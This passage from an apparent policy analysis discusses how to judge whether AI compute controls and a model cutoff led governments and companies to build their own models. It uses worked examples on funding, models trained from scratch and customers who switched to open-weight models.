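Announcements of AI funding or compute made after a control are weak evidence that the control caused them, because governments often rename funds they had already promised. Signed contracts and delivered chips are better evidence. The most convincing case would be a government that had published its AI budget by May 2026 and then raised it in the autumn, citing the June order. South Korea's 200 billion won and Switzerland's 10 million chip-hours are useful baselines. If Switzerland doubled its allocation for Apertus 2.0, which the team plans for 2027, the increase would be worth about $25 million at rental prices. That would be a serious response for a public research project but far too little to produce a frontier model every year.

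**Training from scratch.** Hugging Face pages usually name the model that an adaptation is based on, so researchers can calculate the share of new models trained from scratch. That share can rise even if developers train no more models from scratch. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, 10 trained from scratch and 90 adapted from Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba stops publishing good base models and the number of adaptations falls to 40, the share trained from scratch doubles from 10 to 20 percent. The number of models trained from scratch matters as much as the share, and researchers should weight each one by the compute used to train it, so that a tiny model does not count as much as Apertus.

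If the 2028 count is higher only because Amazon, Nvidia and Meta publish more, the projection will be correct as stated, but the increase will have come from American companies with full access to chips. New frontier developers in India, France or the Gulf would be much stronger evidence that restricted buyers had started building.

A cutoff changes a user's supplier only if the user stays with the substitute after access returns. Suppose 1,000 companies used Fable 5 on June 12, 200 of them moved to open-weight models during the shutdown, and 60 still used those models in October. Some of those 60 would probably have left Anthropic anyway. If 4 percent of similar companies using OpenAI's models, which stayed available, switched to open weights over the same months, then about 40 of the 1,000 would have switched without the cutoff, and its estimated effect is 20 companies.

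Even a careful version of this comparison would probably find little, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable. Few companies can have built a product around it by then, and older Claude models still worked. Companies would have a much stronger reason to leave permanently if they lost a model they had relied on for a year. Their choice between a Chinese model, another American one and a domestic one would show whether the fear of losing access leads to building models or only to switching between them.
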